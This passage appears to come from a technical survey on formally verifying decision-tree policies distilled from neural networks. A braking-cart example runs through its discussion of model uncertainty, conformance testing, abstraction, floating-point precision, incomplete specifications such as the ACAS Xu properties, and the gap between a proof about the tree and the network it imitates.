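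For random systems, an *interval Markov model* replaces each transition probability with a range. A model checker then computes the lowest and highest probability that the property fails. With a brake that fails one time in ten, the original cart crashed with probability 0.118. If the failure rate is known only to lie between 0.05 and 0.2, the crash probability lies between 0.055 and 0.263. These limits assume that the failure rate stays within the range at every step, whatever happened before. If the brake fails at a rate of 0.1 but never recovers from its first failure, the crash probability is 0.271, above the upper limit.

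Marzari and colleagues list uncertainty about the environment as an open problem in the field. Most verification methods assume that the dynamics are known or accurately approximated, and it is unclear how to give guarantees over a set of environments with a manageable amount of computation.

### A model learned from data

Many systems have no convenient equations, so engineers train the dynamics model on recorded data. *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (An, Ding and Du, 2024) did this for heating and cooling in buildings. Its model predicts a zone's temperature 15 minutes ahead from the current temperature, the weather, the number of occupants and the thermostat setting. An optimiser used the model to choose settings, and a decision tree learned to imitate the optimiser's most frequent choice.

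Two of the three checks by An and colleagues test open-loop properties. When the zone is too warm, the tree must choose a setting below the current temperature, and when it is too cold, a setting above it. A program inspects every leaf, so the result is exact. The 1,199-node tree for Pittsburgh passed. The 3,291-node tree for Tucson had 88 faulty nodes, which they corrected by changing the setting to the middle of the comfort range. Neither check uses the learned model, so errors in the model can't invalidate the results. But passing both checks doesn't show that the zone ever becomes comfortable.

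The third check tests whether a comfortable zone stays comfortable, and it does depend on the learned model. An and colleagues estimated the probability of staying comfortable at 94.6% for Pittsburgh and 95.1% for Tucson by sampling states and predicting one step ahead. Any run that leaves the comfort range must do so at some step, so they argue that checking one step is enough, but the share of states that are safe for one step is not the probability that a whole run is safe. If failures were independent, a 94.6% chance of staying comfortable at each step would give only an 80% chance of staying comfortable for an hour.

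An and colleagues also used the same learned model to guide the choice of settings and then to evaluate them, so an error that made a bad setting look good could go unnoticed at both steps. They did test the trees in EnergyPlus, a separate building simulator, for one simulated January in each city, but not in a real building.

### Comparing the model with recordings

*Conformance testing* checks a model against measurements of the real system. The relevant standard for safety is *reachset conformance*, which requires that, for every start state and sequence of inputs, the set of outputs the model can reach at each step contains every output the real system can reach. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) describes this condition as necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties from the model to the system. But nobody can compute the reachable set of a physical system,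 so the test has to use recorded runs instead.

In *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) start with an ordinary model and add ranges of uncertainty to its inputs, start state and equations. A linear program then finds the smallest ranges that account for every recorded run. Their method can also enforce a stricter standard, *trace conformance*, which requires the model to be able to reproduce each recorded sequence of outputs as a whole, so that properties about the order of events also transfer.

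Finite data cannot prove that the model covers every possible run, but they can support a statistical guarantee. With n recorded runs and k adjustable ranges, the expected probability that the model covers a new run is at least 1 − k/(n + 1). For a simulated pendulum with five ranges, 500 runs are enough to guarantee at least 95% coverage with confidence above 99.9999%. Guaranteeing 98% coverage at the same confidence takes about 1,160 runs.

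The new run must come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. For a distilled policy, recordings made while the original network was in control may not represent what happens when the tree is in control. The new run must also be the same length as the recorded ones. The pendulum runs and the runs taken from recordings of an industrial robot all lasted half a second.

The brake test bench shows how large the gap between a model and measurements can be. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues recorded eight braking tests under different conditions, including a wet disc and a corroded one. When they fitted the same equations to each test separately, one parameter ranged from 2.2 to 4.1. A single set of parameters fitted to six of the tests together gave a mean squared error in pressure more than seven times that of any separate fit. A model with uncertainty ranges, fitted to the same six tests,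 enclosed the measurements from all six and from the two left out of the fit.

Lützow, Urbano and colleagues acknowledge that eight tests are too few for a useful guarantee. With six tests and six adjustable ranges, for example, the formula would guarantee an expected coverage of only 1/7. Any guarantee also no longer holds once the hardware or software changes. Until engineers have new measurements, they can widen the ranges by judgement and repeat the safety check, but the result has no statistical basis.

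### Monitoring the model while the system runs

Unlike conformance testing, which relies on past runs, a *model monitor* checks the current run. After each step, it compares the measured state with the previous one and tests whether the verified model could have produced the change. The ModelPlex method derives such monitors automatically from the model, together with a proof that they are correct. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) pairs the monitors with a fallback controller that takes over when they detect a violation. Engineers can also use monitors before deployment, as in *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), where they flag where a driving simulation departs from the verified model.

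A monitor can detect an error too late for any fallback controller to help. In the cart with the delayed brake and the original threshold of 5, the error first becomes visible after the tree brakes at (5, 3). The model predicts (3, 2), but the sensors show (2, 3). The monitor raises an alarm immediately, but a cart at (2, 3) can no longer stop in time.

Fulton and Platzer avoid this by starting with a set of candidate models, each with its own safety proof, and allowing only actions that are safe under all of them. Their algorithm discards a candidate when a measurement contradicts it. A more active version favours actions whose outcomes will distinguish the candidates. They prove that the system never enters an unsafe state, provided that the accurate model is among the candidates and that some action is always safe under all the remaining ones.

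In a cruise-control simulation where an unknown factor scales the car's acceleration, the method had no crashes over 1,000 training episodes, while an earlier method that starts from a single model had 204.

For the cart, the candidates could be a brake with no delay and a brake with a delay of one step. At (8, 3) the algorithm has to brake, because coasting would be unsafe if there is a delay. The next measurement shows which candidate is right, since the cart is at (6, 2) if the brake responded at once and at (5, 3) if it didn't. If there was no delay, the algorithm can return to the threshold of 5, and the cart stops 3 metres from the wall instead of 5, where it would stop with a fixed threshold of 8.

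But if the real delay is two steps, neither candidate is accurate. The cart first moves from (8, 3) to (5, 3), as a one-step delay predicts. It then moves to (2, 3), which contradicts the only remaining model, but by then it is too late to stop.

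## When does a proof over simplified states cover the real ones?

Even if the dynamics model is exact, a proof can be wrong about the real system because it describes states too coarsely. Many proofs use a *state abstraction*, which replaces exact states with coarser ones, such as a band of distances or a cell in a grid. This leaves far fewer states to check, and sometimes the policy itself receives only a coarse reading. Whether the proof covers the real states depends on the rule it uses for which band or cell can follow another.

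### A sensor that rounds up

Suppose the cart has its original brake, with no delay, and its original tree, which brakes when d ≤ 5. But its sensor now rounds the distance up to a multiple of 4, so the tree receives 20 when the wall is 17 to 20 metres away and 8 when it is 5 to 8 metres away.

A simple model represents each reading by one exact distance, such as the reading itself. At a reading of 20 and a speed of 3, the tree coasts. The model moves the cart from 20 metres to 17, then rounds 17 back up to 20, so the modelled cart stays at 20 forever. A verifier that searches this model finds a single state and no crash, and reports that the tree is safe for an unlimited horizon.

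The real cart does this:

(20,3) → (17,3) → (14,3) → (11,3) → (8,3) → (5,3) → (2,3) → (0,2) → crash.

At 5 metres the sensor reads 8, so the tree coasts when it should brake. It first brakes at 2 metres, which is too late.

An abstraction is *sound* if every real transition has an abstract counterpart. Let F(s) be the state that the closed loop moves to from s, and let α(s) be the abstract state that contains s. For every state s, the abstraction must include a transition from α(s) to α(F(s)). It may also include transitions that the real system never makes. Every real run then has a matching path through the abstract states, so if no path from the start reaches an abstract state that contains an unsafe state, no real run is unsafe.

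The model with one distance per reading fails this condition. A cart at 17 metres moves to 14, which changes the reading from 20 to 16, but the model has no transition from 20 to 16. To make the abstraction sound, we have to move every distance in the band. At speed 3 this gives:

| Reading | Possible distances | Action | Distances after one step | Next reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 to 20 | Coast | 14 to 17 | 16 or 20 |
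| 16 | 13 to 16 | Coast | 10 to 13 | 12 or 16 |
| 12 | 9 to 12 | Coast | 6 to 9 | 8 or 12 |
| 8 | 5 to 8 | Coast | 2 to 5 | 4 or 8 |
| 4 | 1 to 4 | Brake | −1 to 2 | 0, 4 or crash |

The last row shows the possible crash, which may not be real because a path through the table may switch from one distance to another within a band. No real cart can follow the shortest path to a crash, which has the readings 20, 16, 12, 8 and 4. A cart that starts at 17 metres or more is still at least 5 metres away after four steps, so its reading cannot be 4. But the longer path 20, 20, 16, 12, 8, 8, 4, 0 matches the real run above.

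If the tree brakes at readings of 8 or less, the same method proves it safe. The cart then coasts only when it is at least 9 metres away, and it is at least 6 metres away when it begins to brake. Tracking the bands down to speed 0 adds some distances the cart can't reach, but none of them leads to a crash. The same condition applies to larger models, including the model of Farooq and Iqbal's drones, which uses a grid of positions and estimates of the neighbouring drones.

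### Predicate abstraction

*Policy predicate abstraction* builds such a table automatically. It describes states with a list of *predicates*, conditions such as x = 7 or x ≤ y that are true or false in each state. States in which the same predicates are true form one abstract state. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) introduced the method for neural-network policies, and Jain and colleagues later extended it to tree ensembles.

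For any two abstract states A and B and any action, the software uses a solver to check whether A contains a state in which the policy chooses that action and the action can lead to B. The abstraction includes the transition exactly when such a state exists, so the abstraction is sound and every abstract transition corresponds to at least one real transition.

Each query concerns a single decision, so its formula needs only one copy of the policy. A formula for a whole run, like the one Bastani and colleagues used for their simple version of Pong, needs a copy for every step. Such a formula can be solvable for a small tree, but for a neural network it soon becomes too hard to solve.

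A path to an unsafe state is *spurious* if no real run follows it. Suppose the cart has its exact sensor back, so the tree with threshold 5 is safe again, but the proof still uses the bands from the table. The band from 5 to 8 metres now contains one distance at which the tree brakes and three at which it coasts. Coasting can lead into the band from 1 to 4 metres, and a cart that is 1 metre away at speed 3 crashes. The abstraction therefore contains a spurious path to a crash, even though the tree is safe.

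The remedy is to add predicates. The first version of the method relied on predicates chosen by hand. A year later, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, automated the choice. Their program starts with no predicates and repeats the following steps:

1. *Search for an abstract path* from a start state to an unsafe state. If there is none, the policy is safe for any number of steps.
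2. *Test the path without the policy.* Ask a solver whether the path's sequence of actions could lead from a start state to an unsafe state at all. If it couldn't, add predicates that expose the step where the sequence fails, and search again.
3. *Test the policy.* Take one concrete run that follows the sequence, and check which action the policy chooses in each state. If it chooses the same actions throughout, the run is a real counterexample and the policy is unsafe.
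4. *Split.* Otherwise the policy chooses a different action in some state s. The abstract transition must then come from another state in the same group, called the *witness*, where the policy does choose the required action. Add a predicate that separates s from the witness, and search again.

In the cart's false alarm, one candidate run coasts from (5, 3) to (2, 3), then brakes twice and crashes. The tree would brake at (5, 3), however. It does coast at (6, 3), which can serve as the witness, so the new predicate is d < 6, which for whole metres is the tree's own threshold. The alarm persists until a further predicate, such as d < 3, separates distances 3 and 4, which the cart can reach at speed 3, from distances 1 and 2, which it can't reach at that speed. The abstraction then has no path to a crash.

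Every refinement separates at least two states that were previously grouped together. If the state space is finite, the program must therefore end with either a proof or a real counterexample, given enough time and memory.

Vinzent and colleagues tested the program on 27 small networks trained to stack blocks, slide tiles or deliver packages. Within 12 hours per network, its main version proved 14 safe and 6 unsafe, and left 7 undecided. The general-purpose model checker nuXmv found all 6 unsafe networks, some of them much faster, but did not prove any network safe. Larger networks took much longer. On one four-block problem, the time rose from 6 minutes with 16 units in each of the two hidden layers to 7 hours with 64 units per layer.

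Verification depends heavily on which predicates the program adds. Vinzent, Wu and colleagues tried splitting only on variables that affect the network's decision near the witness (*Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*). This sometimes made verification faster, but no version was clearly best. Other work extends the approach to probabilities. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann compute upper and lower bounds on the probability of reaching an unsafe state (*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, 2026). *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds its abstraction from bounds on a network's action probabilities.

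For tree ensembles, Jain and colleagues replaced the network solver with Veritas, a tool made for such models. Veritas accepts only box-shaped conditions, each of which limits one variable, so it can't directly handle a condition such as y − x = 3. They therefore added trees to the ensemble. Whenever the condition is false, these trees lower the score of the action in question by the full gap between the highest and lowest scores the ensemble can give, so Veritas finds no solution that breaks the condition.

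The ensembles were usually much faster to verify than the networks they imitate. In several cases, verifying the ensemble succeeded, sometimes within seconds, while verifying the network timed out after 12 hours. The Turtlebot results also show how an abstraction can leave out irrelevant detail. For the safe network, verification took about the same time however far away the obstacle was, because the method always found the same small reason for safety.

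Exact search is sometimes faster than abstraction, however. On the 30 ensembles with integer variables, predicate abstraction finished 26, and the exact searches by Schubert and Höller finished 29. For one ensemble, predicate abstraction took 53 minutes and the best exact search took just over 2. But the exact searches do not apply to the Turtlebot, whose sensor readings are continuous.

### From images to features

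So far, apart from the rounding sensor, the policy has received the true value of every variable. In practice, something has to measure or compute those values. VIPER's Atari Pong tree, for example, gets them from a feature extractor that reads the screen. If the extractor puts the ball in the wrong place, the tree responds to a state the game is not in. A proof about the tree covers the whole system only if it also accounts for errors in the extractor.

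One way is to treat the error as a bounded disturbance, so that the policy receives s + e instead of s. The rounding sensor overestimates the distance by 0 to 3 metres. A tree that brakes at readings of 8 or less is safe with *any* whole-metre sensor whose errors stay in that range, because it coasts only at readings of 9 or more, when the true distance is at least 6 metres. At least 3 metres remain after the step, so the invariant from the original proof still holds.

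*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) does this for systems in continuous time. The method works backwards from the unsafe states to find every start state from which the worst possible errors could cause a failure. In one example, an aircraft taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the centreline for 20 seconds. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering command.

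To set the error limits, Lin and colleagues ran the network on images from a flight simulator and measured the errors in its estimates. They then chose limits wide enough to include a given share of these errors. The aircraft is provably safe from its start position with limits that cover up to 99.68% of the errors. With limits that cover 99.7%, the same steering formula is unsafe, although other settings of its two parameters remain safe.

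As with the heating policy, small risks at each step accumulate over a run. If a run used 200 images with independent errors, all the errors would fall within the limits only about 53% of the time. A larger error might not push the aircraft off the runway, but the proof would not apply to that run. The limits are also based on simulated images, and a real camera may produce larger errors.

The second example is a rover whose position estimate becomes less accurate the longer it drives in the dark. Lin and colleagues compared their analysis with 10,000 simulated runs, with random estimation errors, from each point in a grid of start states. The simulations missed many start states from which the rover can crash. A crash may require a particular sequence of errors, which random sampling rarely produces.

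A different approach includes a model of the camera in the proof. No formula gives the image that a camera will record in each state of a complex scene, so researchers train a generative model to produce the images instead. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) computes, for each set of states, bounds on the images the model can produce, then on the actions the controller can take, and finally on the next states.

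Researchers disagree about how much these images should vary. The 2026 method gives the generative model an extra input, called a latent vector, so that it can produce different images of the same state. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) argues that this input harms verification because it has no physical meaning, so the proof has to allow a wide range of values and covers a much larger set of images than necessary. Its method therefore generates exactly one image per state. This makes the sets smaller, but a real camera can record different images of the same state, for instance when the light changes. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) instead calculates how far each pixel can change when objects in the scene move, so it covers a specific, physically meaningful kind of variation.

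As with a dynamics model, the proof carries over to the real system only if the generative model's images include what the camera would record. A distilled policy also loses part of its advantage if a neural network extracts its features, because a proof that starts from images must then cover that network as well as the tree.

### The code that runs

Even with perfect features, the tree that runs on the machine may differ slightly from the tree in the proof, because computers store most numbers with limited precision, usually 32 or 64 bits. Suppose the wall is 30 centimetres further away, so the cart's distances are 5.3, 6.3 and so on, and its tree brakes when d ≤ 5.3. In exact arithmetic this is as safe as before. But if the software stores the distance in 32 bits and the threshold in 64, a distance of 5.3 becomes about 5.3000002, the test fails and the cart coasts. It moves to 2.3 metres,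 brakes to 0.3 and then crashes.

The widely used library scikit-learn makes this kind of comparison. *Float, double with ONNX* (2019), a note by a developer of conversion software, describes how scikit-learn's trees compare 32-bit features with 64-bit thresholds. The exported trees sometimes gave different results because ONNX, a file format for moving trained models between systems, treated both numbers as having the same precision.

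A tree's output can jump at a threshold, so a tiny rounding error can change it a lot. ONNX's *Issues when switching to float* shows this with an example designed to fail. After export, one of the tree's predictions changed by 191. The largest difference fell to 0.00002 when the software kept 64-bit numbers until just before the tree. In a policy, such a jump could mean coasting instead of braking.

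The steps before the tree can cause the same problem. ONNX's *Discrepencies with StandardScaler* describes a converter that replaces division by y with multiplication by 1/y. The two are equal in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make them differ enough to change the path through the tree. Other tree libraries are also affected. According to the R package documentation *Float precision at split boundaries*, XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and Cubist all store thresholds in 32 bits, so a system that uses 64 bits may send a borderline input down a different branch.

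A verifier therefore has to use the same arithmetic as the deployed software. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) requires this of its tool, VoTE, which uses 32-bit numbers to match scikit-learn. But a verifier that also rounds the thresholds to 32 bits would not reproduce scikit-learn's mixed comparison. For ensembles, the order of operations also has to match, because summing the trees' outputs and then dividing can give a slightly different result from dividing each output first.

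Neural networks are more exposed to this problem because their outputs come from long sums. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that verifiers that ignore rounding can wrongly declare a network robust. Other verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations, but they still prove a property of the network as computed in exact arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proved that such a proof does not guarantee the property for the network that actually runs.

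The order of additions is one reason. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, but 1 if it cancels the large numbers first. The order can depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the computer handles at once. None of the verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested was sound for deployed networks. They showed this with networks built to behave differently in different computing environments, so the tests don't measure how often ordinary networks are affected. They expect a sound verifier to need strong assumptions about the environment, such as a fixed and known order of operations.

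A single decision tree avoids the problem with sums, because it only compares numbers. Its remaining risk is an input very close to a threshold. In the example with the moved wall, a threshold of 5.8 would remove the risk, since the cart brakes at the same distances as before and none of them is near 5.8. Storing a number in 32 bits changes it by at most about 6 parts in 100 million, so a proof that already allows for sensor error can also cover this rounding error by slightly widening the error limit.

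## What do the checked properties leave out?

Even if the dynamics model is exact and the code that runs is identical to the tree in the proof, the proof guarantees only the property that somebody wrote down.

For the cart, that property is "never crash". A policy that brakes at every step satisfies it too. From (20, 3) the cart moves to (18, 2) and (17, 1), then stops for good 17 metres from the wall, because neither action can raise its speed. Under the verified tree, the cart gets closer but still stops for good 2 metres short. If the cart has to deliver something to the wall, both policies fail, even though they are provably safe.

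Besides omitting a goal, the checked properties may describe single decisions when the danger comes from a sequence of them, cover too few start states or steps, or allow a certain share of failures.

### Goals nobody wrote down

A better policy brakes only when coasting would take the cart out of the invariant, which happens when d < v(v+1)/2. From (20, 3), this policy follows the tree's run as far as (3, 2), then coasts to (1, 2) and brakes to (0, 1) and (0, 0). It never crashes, and it stops exactly at the wall from every start state in the invariant with a speed of at least 1. The policy that always brakes also satisfies "never crash", so distinguishing the two requires a second property, such as "the cart eventually stops at d = 0".

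Manganaris and colleagues use the example of an office robot to separate such requirements. The robot must never enter the conference room while people are using it, must visit the break room at least once, and must keep returning to two offices. A robot that never leaves the storage room meets the first requirement but fails the other two.

Adaptive cruise control has the same problem. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer point out in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) that a car that always brakes at full force would never hit the car in front. A network can learn to balance braking against other goals, such as accelerating gently or not falling behind, but the safety property includes none of these goals.

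### Smooth steering is not staying on the track

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) distilled a network that drives in the racing simulator TORCS into short programs. The programs compute steering and acceleration from recent sensor readings.

One of their proofs shows that the steering command changes by less than 0.11 from one step to the next if the car's position relative to the middle of the track has changed by less than 0.006 in total over the last few readings, on the sensor's own scale. A similar proof limits the change in acceleration to 0.49 when the engine speed has barely changed. They also proved limits on the size of the commands, but they call these "not very useful" because the simulator cuts off extreme commands anyway. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proved a weaker smoothness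 property for a later driving program.

Like the local robustness of the Pong tree, these properties are open-loop, and the proofs don't account for the shape of the track or the motion of the car. A program that holds the wheel at a fixed angle steers perfectly smoothly but leaves the track at the first bend that doesn't match that angle. The steering property also sets no limit on steering when the readings change quickly, as they might in a skid.

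The evidence that the programs stay on the track comes from simulated laps. When Verma and colleagues blocked two important sensors half the time, the program drove 1,976 metres on one track before it crashed, while the network drove only 21. This suggests that the program is more robust than the network, but that does not follow from the smoothness proofs.

### Ten properties of a collision-avoidance system

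The difference between open-loop and closed-loop claims had serious consequences for research on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, the system advises a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right, or reports "clear of conflict".

The designers had computed its policy as a table of scores for five advisories in 120 million states. Even after an earlier reduction, the table took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a 2.4-megabyte network to reproduce the scores. Its advisory differed from the table's in 2.02% of states, compared with more than 6% for decision trees of up to 100 megabytes. A later version used 45 smaller networks, one for each combination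 of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten open-loop properties of these networks. Six held for every network they tested, and another held for 41 networks and was undecided for four. The check of one property ran out of time. Another property failed on 35 networks, and they judged those failures acceptable. The last failed on the only network they tested it on, which exposed a discrepancy between the network and the table. They planned to correct this by retraining.

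One of the six proved properties is that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The proof covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the protected aircraft flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. At those speeds they meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn moves the protected aircraft sideways by less than 30 feet in that time, and a near mid-air collision means passing within 500 feet. The proof is correct, but if the aircraft are at the same altitude, no advisory given at that point can prevent a near mid-air collision.

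Katz and colleagues left the question of whether following the advisories avoids collisions to future work.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022) took up that question in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. Their assumptions favour the system. The intruder flies straight, both aircraft keep a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the protected aircraft follows every advisory immediately and exactly. Real conditions would be worse, but the system should at least be safe under these.

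Their method, *quantised state backreachability*, first changes the system slightly by rounding the positions, speeds and headings before they reach the networks. The networks then receive only a finite number of different inputs, so a program can check them by running them on each input, whatever their size. In the first attempt, the rounding steps were 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The program divided all the collision states into 1,267,200 groups and did the following for each:

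1. Compute every state from which the aircraft could have entered the group one second later, given the turn in progress.
2. Run the networks on the rounded versions of these states, and keep the states in which they advise that turn.
3. Repeat from the states that remain. If there are none, the system cannot reach this group. If one of them is more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, where the system is not yet active, there is a path from a permitted start state to a collision.
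4. Replay the path without rounding. If the collision disappears, use finer rounding and search again.

If every group runs out of earlier states, the rounded system is safe. Bak and Tran proved that repeated refinement eventually either reaches this result or finds a real collision in the unrounded system. But a safety proof for the rounded system does not cover the unrounded one, so engineers who want to rely on the proof would have to build the rounding into the aircraft.

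The search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one encounter, the aircraft start at the same altitude, 61,462 feet apart. The intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second, while the protected aircraft flies at 114 feet per second. If both flew straight, they would pass about 4,250 feet apart. The system first reports "clear of conflict", then advises a weak right turn when the aircraft are 54,540 feet apart. It keeps advising right turns, some strong, until the protected aircraft has turned almost 90 degrees and is in the intruder's path. About a minute after the start, the two are 254 feet apart.

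No state in this encounter falls within the input ranges of any of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked, so the networks could have passed all ten and still caused the collision. The result is about the compressed copy and does not show whether the original table would also fail in this encounter.

### Start states and steps outside the proof

Bak and Tran then looked for conditions where a proof would succeed. When they restricted the protected aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the rounded system passed all 3.7 million checks in about 32 minutes. But the full operating range starts at 100 feet per second, and they found a real collision at 964. So whether the system is "proved safe" depends on which speeds the proof covers.

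An earlier closed-loop proof was narrower. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) proved that simpler networks inspired by ACAS X were safe under bounded aircraft dynamics, but found that relaxing the bounds could lead to unsafe encounters. According to Bak and Tran, the proof for horizontal turns also fixed the protected aircraft's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185.

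A short horizon can hide failures in the same way. The cart that brakes at d ≤ 4 is safe for seven steps and crashes on the eighth. Teuber and colleagues consider guarantees that last only seconds insufficient for many real systems, such as a cruise controller, which has to be safe however long the trip is.

### Failures that a threshold allows

Some properties, such as those in Farooq and Iqbal's drone study, only set a minimum probability of success, so they allow some failures. If the brake fails one time in ten, the cart controlled by the tree crashes with probability 0.118. The tree would still satisfy the property "avoid a crash with probability at least 0.85".

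A threshold also doesn't show which failures remain. If the probability is an average over start states, a policy can reach 99% and still fail every time from one start state in a hundred.

Julian and colleagues simulated 10 million ACAS Xu encounters with sensor noise. The probability of a near mid-air collision was 0.0001451 with their final networks and 0.0001472 with the table, so the networks were slightly safer by this measure. But networks of this kind can steer an aircraft into a collision that would not otherwise have happened. Bak and Tran warn that the usual risk measure, which compares the number of collisions with and without the system, can hide such cases.

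An absolute guarantee is sometimes impossible. For example, no policy can always avoid a faster intruder that deliberately steers toward the aircraft. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) uses collision avoidance as its example and bounds the risk instead of trying to rule it out. Adding a separate property for the worst kind of failure can make such a bound more informative. This property could require, for example, that the system never cause a collision that flying straight would have avoided.

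### Looking for missing properties

A *vacuity check* tests for properties that hold for the wrong reason. The standard example is "every request eventually receives a grant", which is true of any system that never sends a request. Under the formal definition in *LASA* (2025), a system satisfies a formula vacuously if some part of the formula does not affect the result. To test this, a program can replace that part with "false" and run the verification again, as *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) does for requirements with speeds and deadlines.

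For example, suppose the cart's property is "whenever the cart is within 1 metre of the wall, its speed is at most 1". Under the verified tree, a cart starting from (20, 3) never gets that close. The property would hold whatever condition replaced "its speed is at most 1", so proving it gives no information about how the tree behaves near the wall.

Such mistakes are common in hardware design. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes an earlier finding that about 20% of specifications pass vacuously when engineers first verify a new design, and that these passes always indicate a real problem. Commercial model checkers now include vacuity checks as standard, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026).

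But a vacuity check examines only the properties already on the list. The property "d never falls below 0" passes the check for the cart that always brakes. Engineers can find missing properties by running the verifier on policies they have deliberately broken. If one of these policies passes, the list needs another property. The table shows this test for the cart, starting from (20, 3).

| Policy | Outcome | Never crashes? | Stops within 2 metres of the wall? |
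|---|---|---|---|
| Always coast | Crash | No | No |
| Brake when d ≤ 4 | Crash | No | No |
| Always brake | Stops at 17 metres | Yes | No |
| Brake when d ≤ 8 | Stops at 5 metres | Yes | No |
| Brake when d ≤ 5 | Stops at 2 metres | Yes | Yes |
| Brake when d < v(v+1)/2 | Stops at the wall | Yes | Yes |

The ACAS Xu properties cover only certain ranges of inputs. A policy that copied the networks inside those ranges and turned toward the intruder everywhere else would pass every check that the networks pass. A policy that always advises a strong right turn would pass the check for an intruder straight ahead, but it would fail other properties on the list, which require "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away.

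This method depends on someone thinking of the right way to break the policy. *Hazard analysis* is more systematic because it starts from the possible harm. In one form, systems-theoretic process analysis, analysts check whether each control action could lead to harm if the controller fails to give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time, or applies it for too long or too short a time. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) cites a 2023 application of this analysis to a neural-network controller.

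The head-on property addresses a missing turn, whereas the hazard in Bak and Tran's encounter is a turn that the system should not have advised. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes the danger that a wrong advisory could send an aircraft toward the intruder instead of away from it. An analyst who asked about unnecessary turns could have added a property for them before anyone found the encounter, but even a careful hazard analysis cannot guarantee a complete list of hazards.

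### What a narrow proof is still worth

A defender of narrow properties can accept all of this, including that no list is complete, and still argue that each proved property rules out a named failure in every state it covers. No finite number of tests can do that when the states are continuous. The ACAS Xu results support this view. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulations of encounters in which the vertical separation was changing. None of the simulated collisions involved a protected aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, but their backward search found a collision at 964. Failed checks are also useful because they give engineers a specific error to correct, and engineers can check the same property in every later version.

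This defence works when the property describes the harm itself in the closed loop, as "never crash" does for the cart. A buyer then knows that the cart will not hit the wall, even if it fails in other ways, as long as the dynamics model is accurate and the cart starts in a state the proof covers.

It can also work for an open-loop property, if someone has derived the property from a proof about the dynamics. For the cart, the right property is "inside the invariant, brake whenever d < v(v+1)/2". Any policy that satisfies it is safe from every start state in the invariant, because the cart then coasts only when coasting keeps it in the invariant. Teuber and colleagues use the same idea for neural networks. They start with a set of control choices proven safe for unlimited time, then check that the network always chooses from that set.

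The defence is much weaker for smooth steering or the head-on advisory, because ruling out the named failure does not rule out the harm. A car can leave the track smoothly, and two aircraft can collide after the system advises a turn. Removing one failure can also make the policy worse in ways the checked properties don't cover. For example, the average return of König and colleagues' cart-pole trees fell as their safety proofs grew longer.

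## Why does a proof about the tree not apply to the network it imitates?

The proof covers only the tree, even if the dynamics model is exact, the states in the proof are the real ones, and the property describes the harm itself. The network does not appear in any of the proof's premises. Engineers trained the tree to imitate the network, but the verifier does not use that fact, so the proof would be the same if somebody had written the tree by hand.

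A conclusion about the network needs a further premise that connects the two policies. One sufficient premise is that the network chooses the same action as the tree at every state the tree can reach from the start states, since the two would then produce identical runs. Fidelity does not establish this, because it is only the share of sampled states where the two agree. In *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, Tian, Zhi and colleagues call the results of verifying an extracted tree only "probably approximately correct" because nothing guarantees that the tree is equivalent to its network.

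### One wrong action

The cart's tree brakes when d ≤ 5, and we proved that it never crashes. Suppose the network it imitates chooses the same action at every state except (5, 3), where the network coasts. From (20, 3), the network takes the same actions as the tree for five steps. It then coasts at (5, 3) and crashes on the eighth step, as the tree with a threshold of 4 did.

To measure fidelity, we can let the tree drive for 100 steps and compare its action with the network's at each state. They differ only once, at (5, 3), so fidelity is 99%. In 92 of the 100 states, the cart is already parked at (2, 0), where neither action can move it. A run of 1,000 steps would raise fidelity to 99.9%, but the network would still crash when it drives. If we measure fidelity with the network driving instead, it makes eight decisions before the crash, and the tree's action matches seven of them, so fidelity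 is 87.5%.

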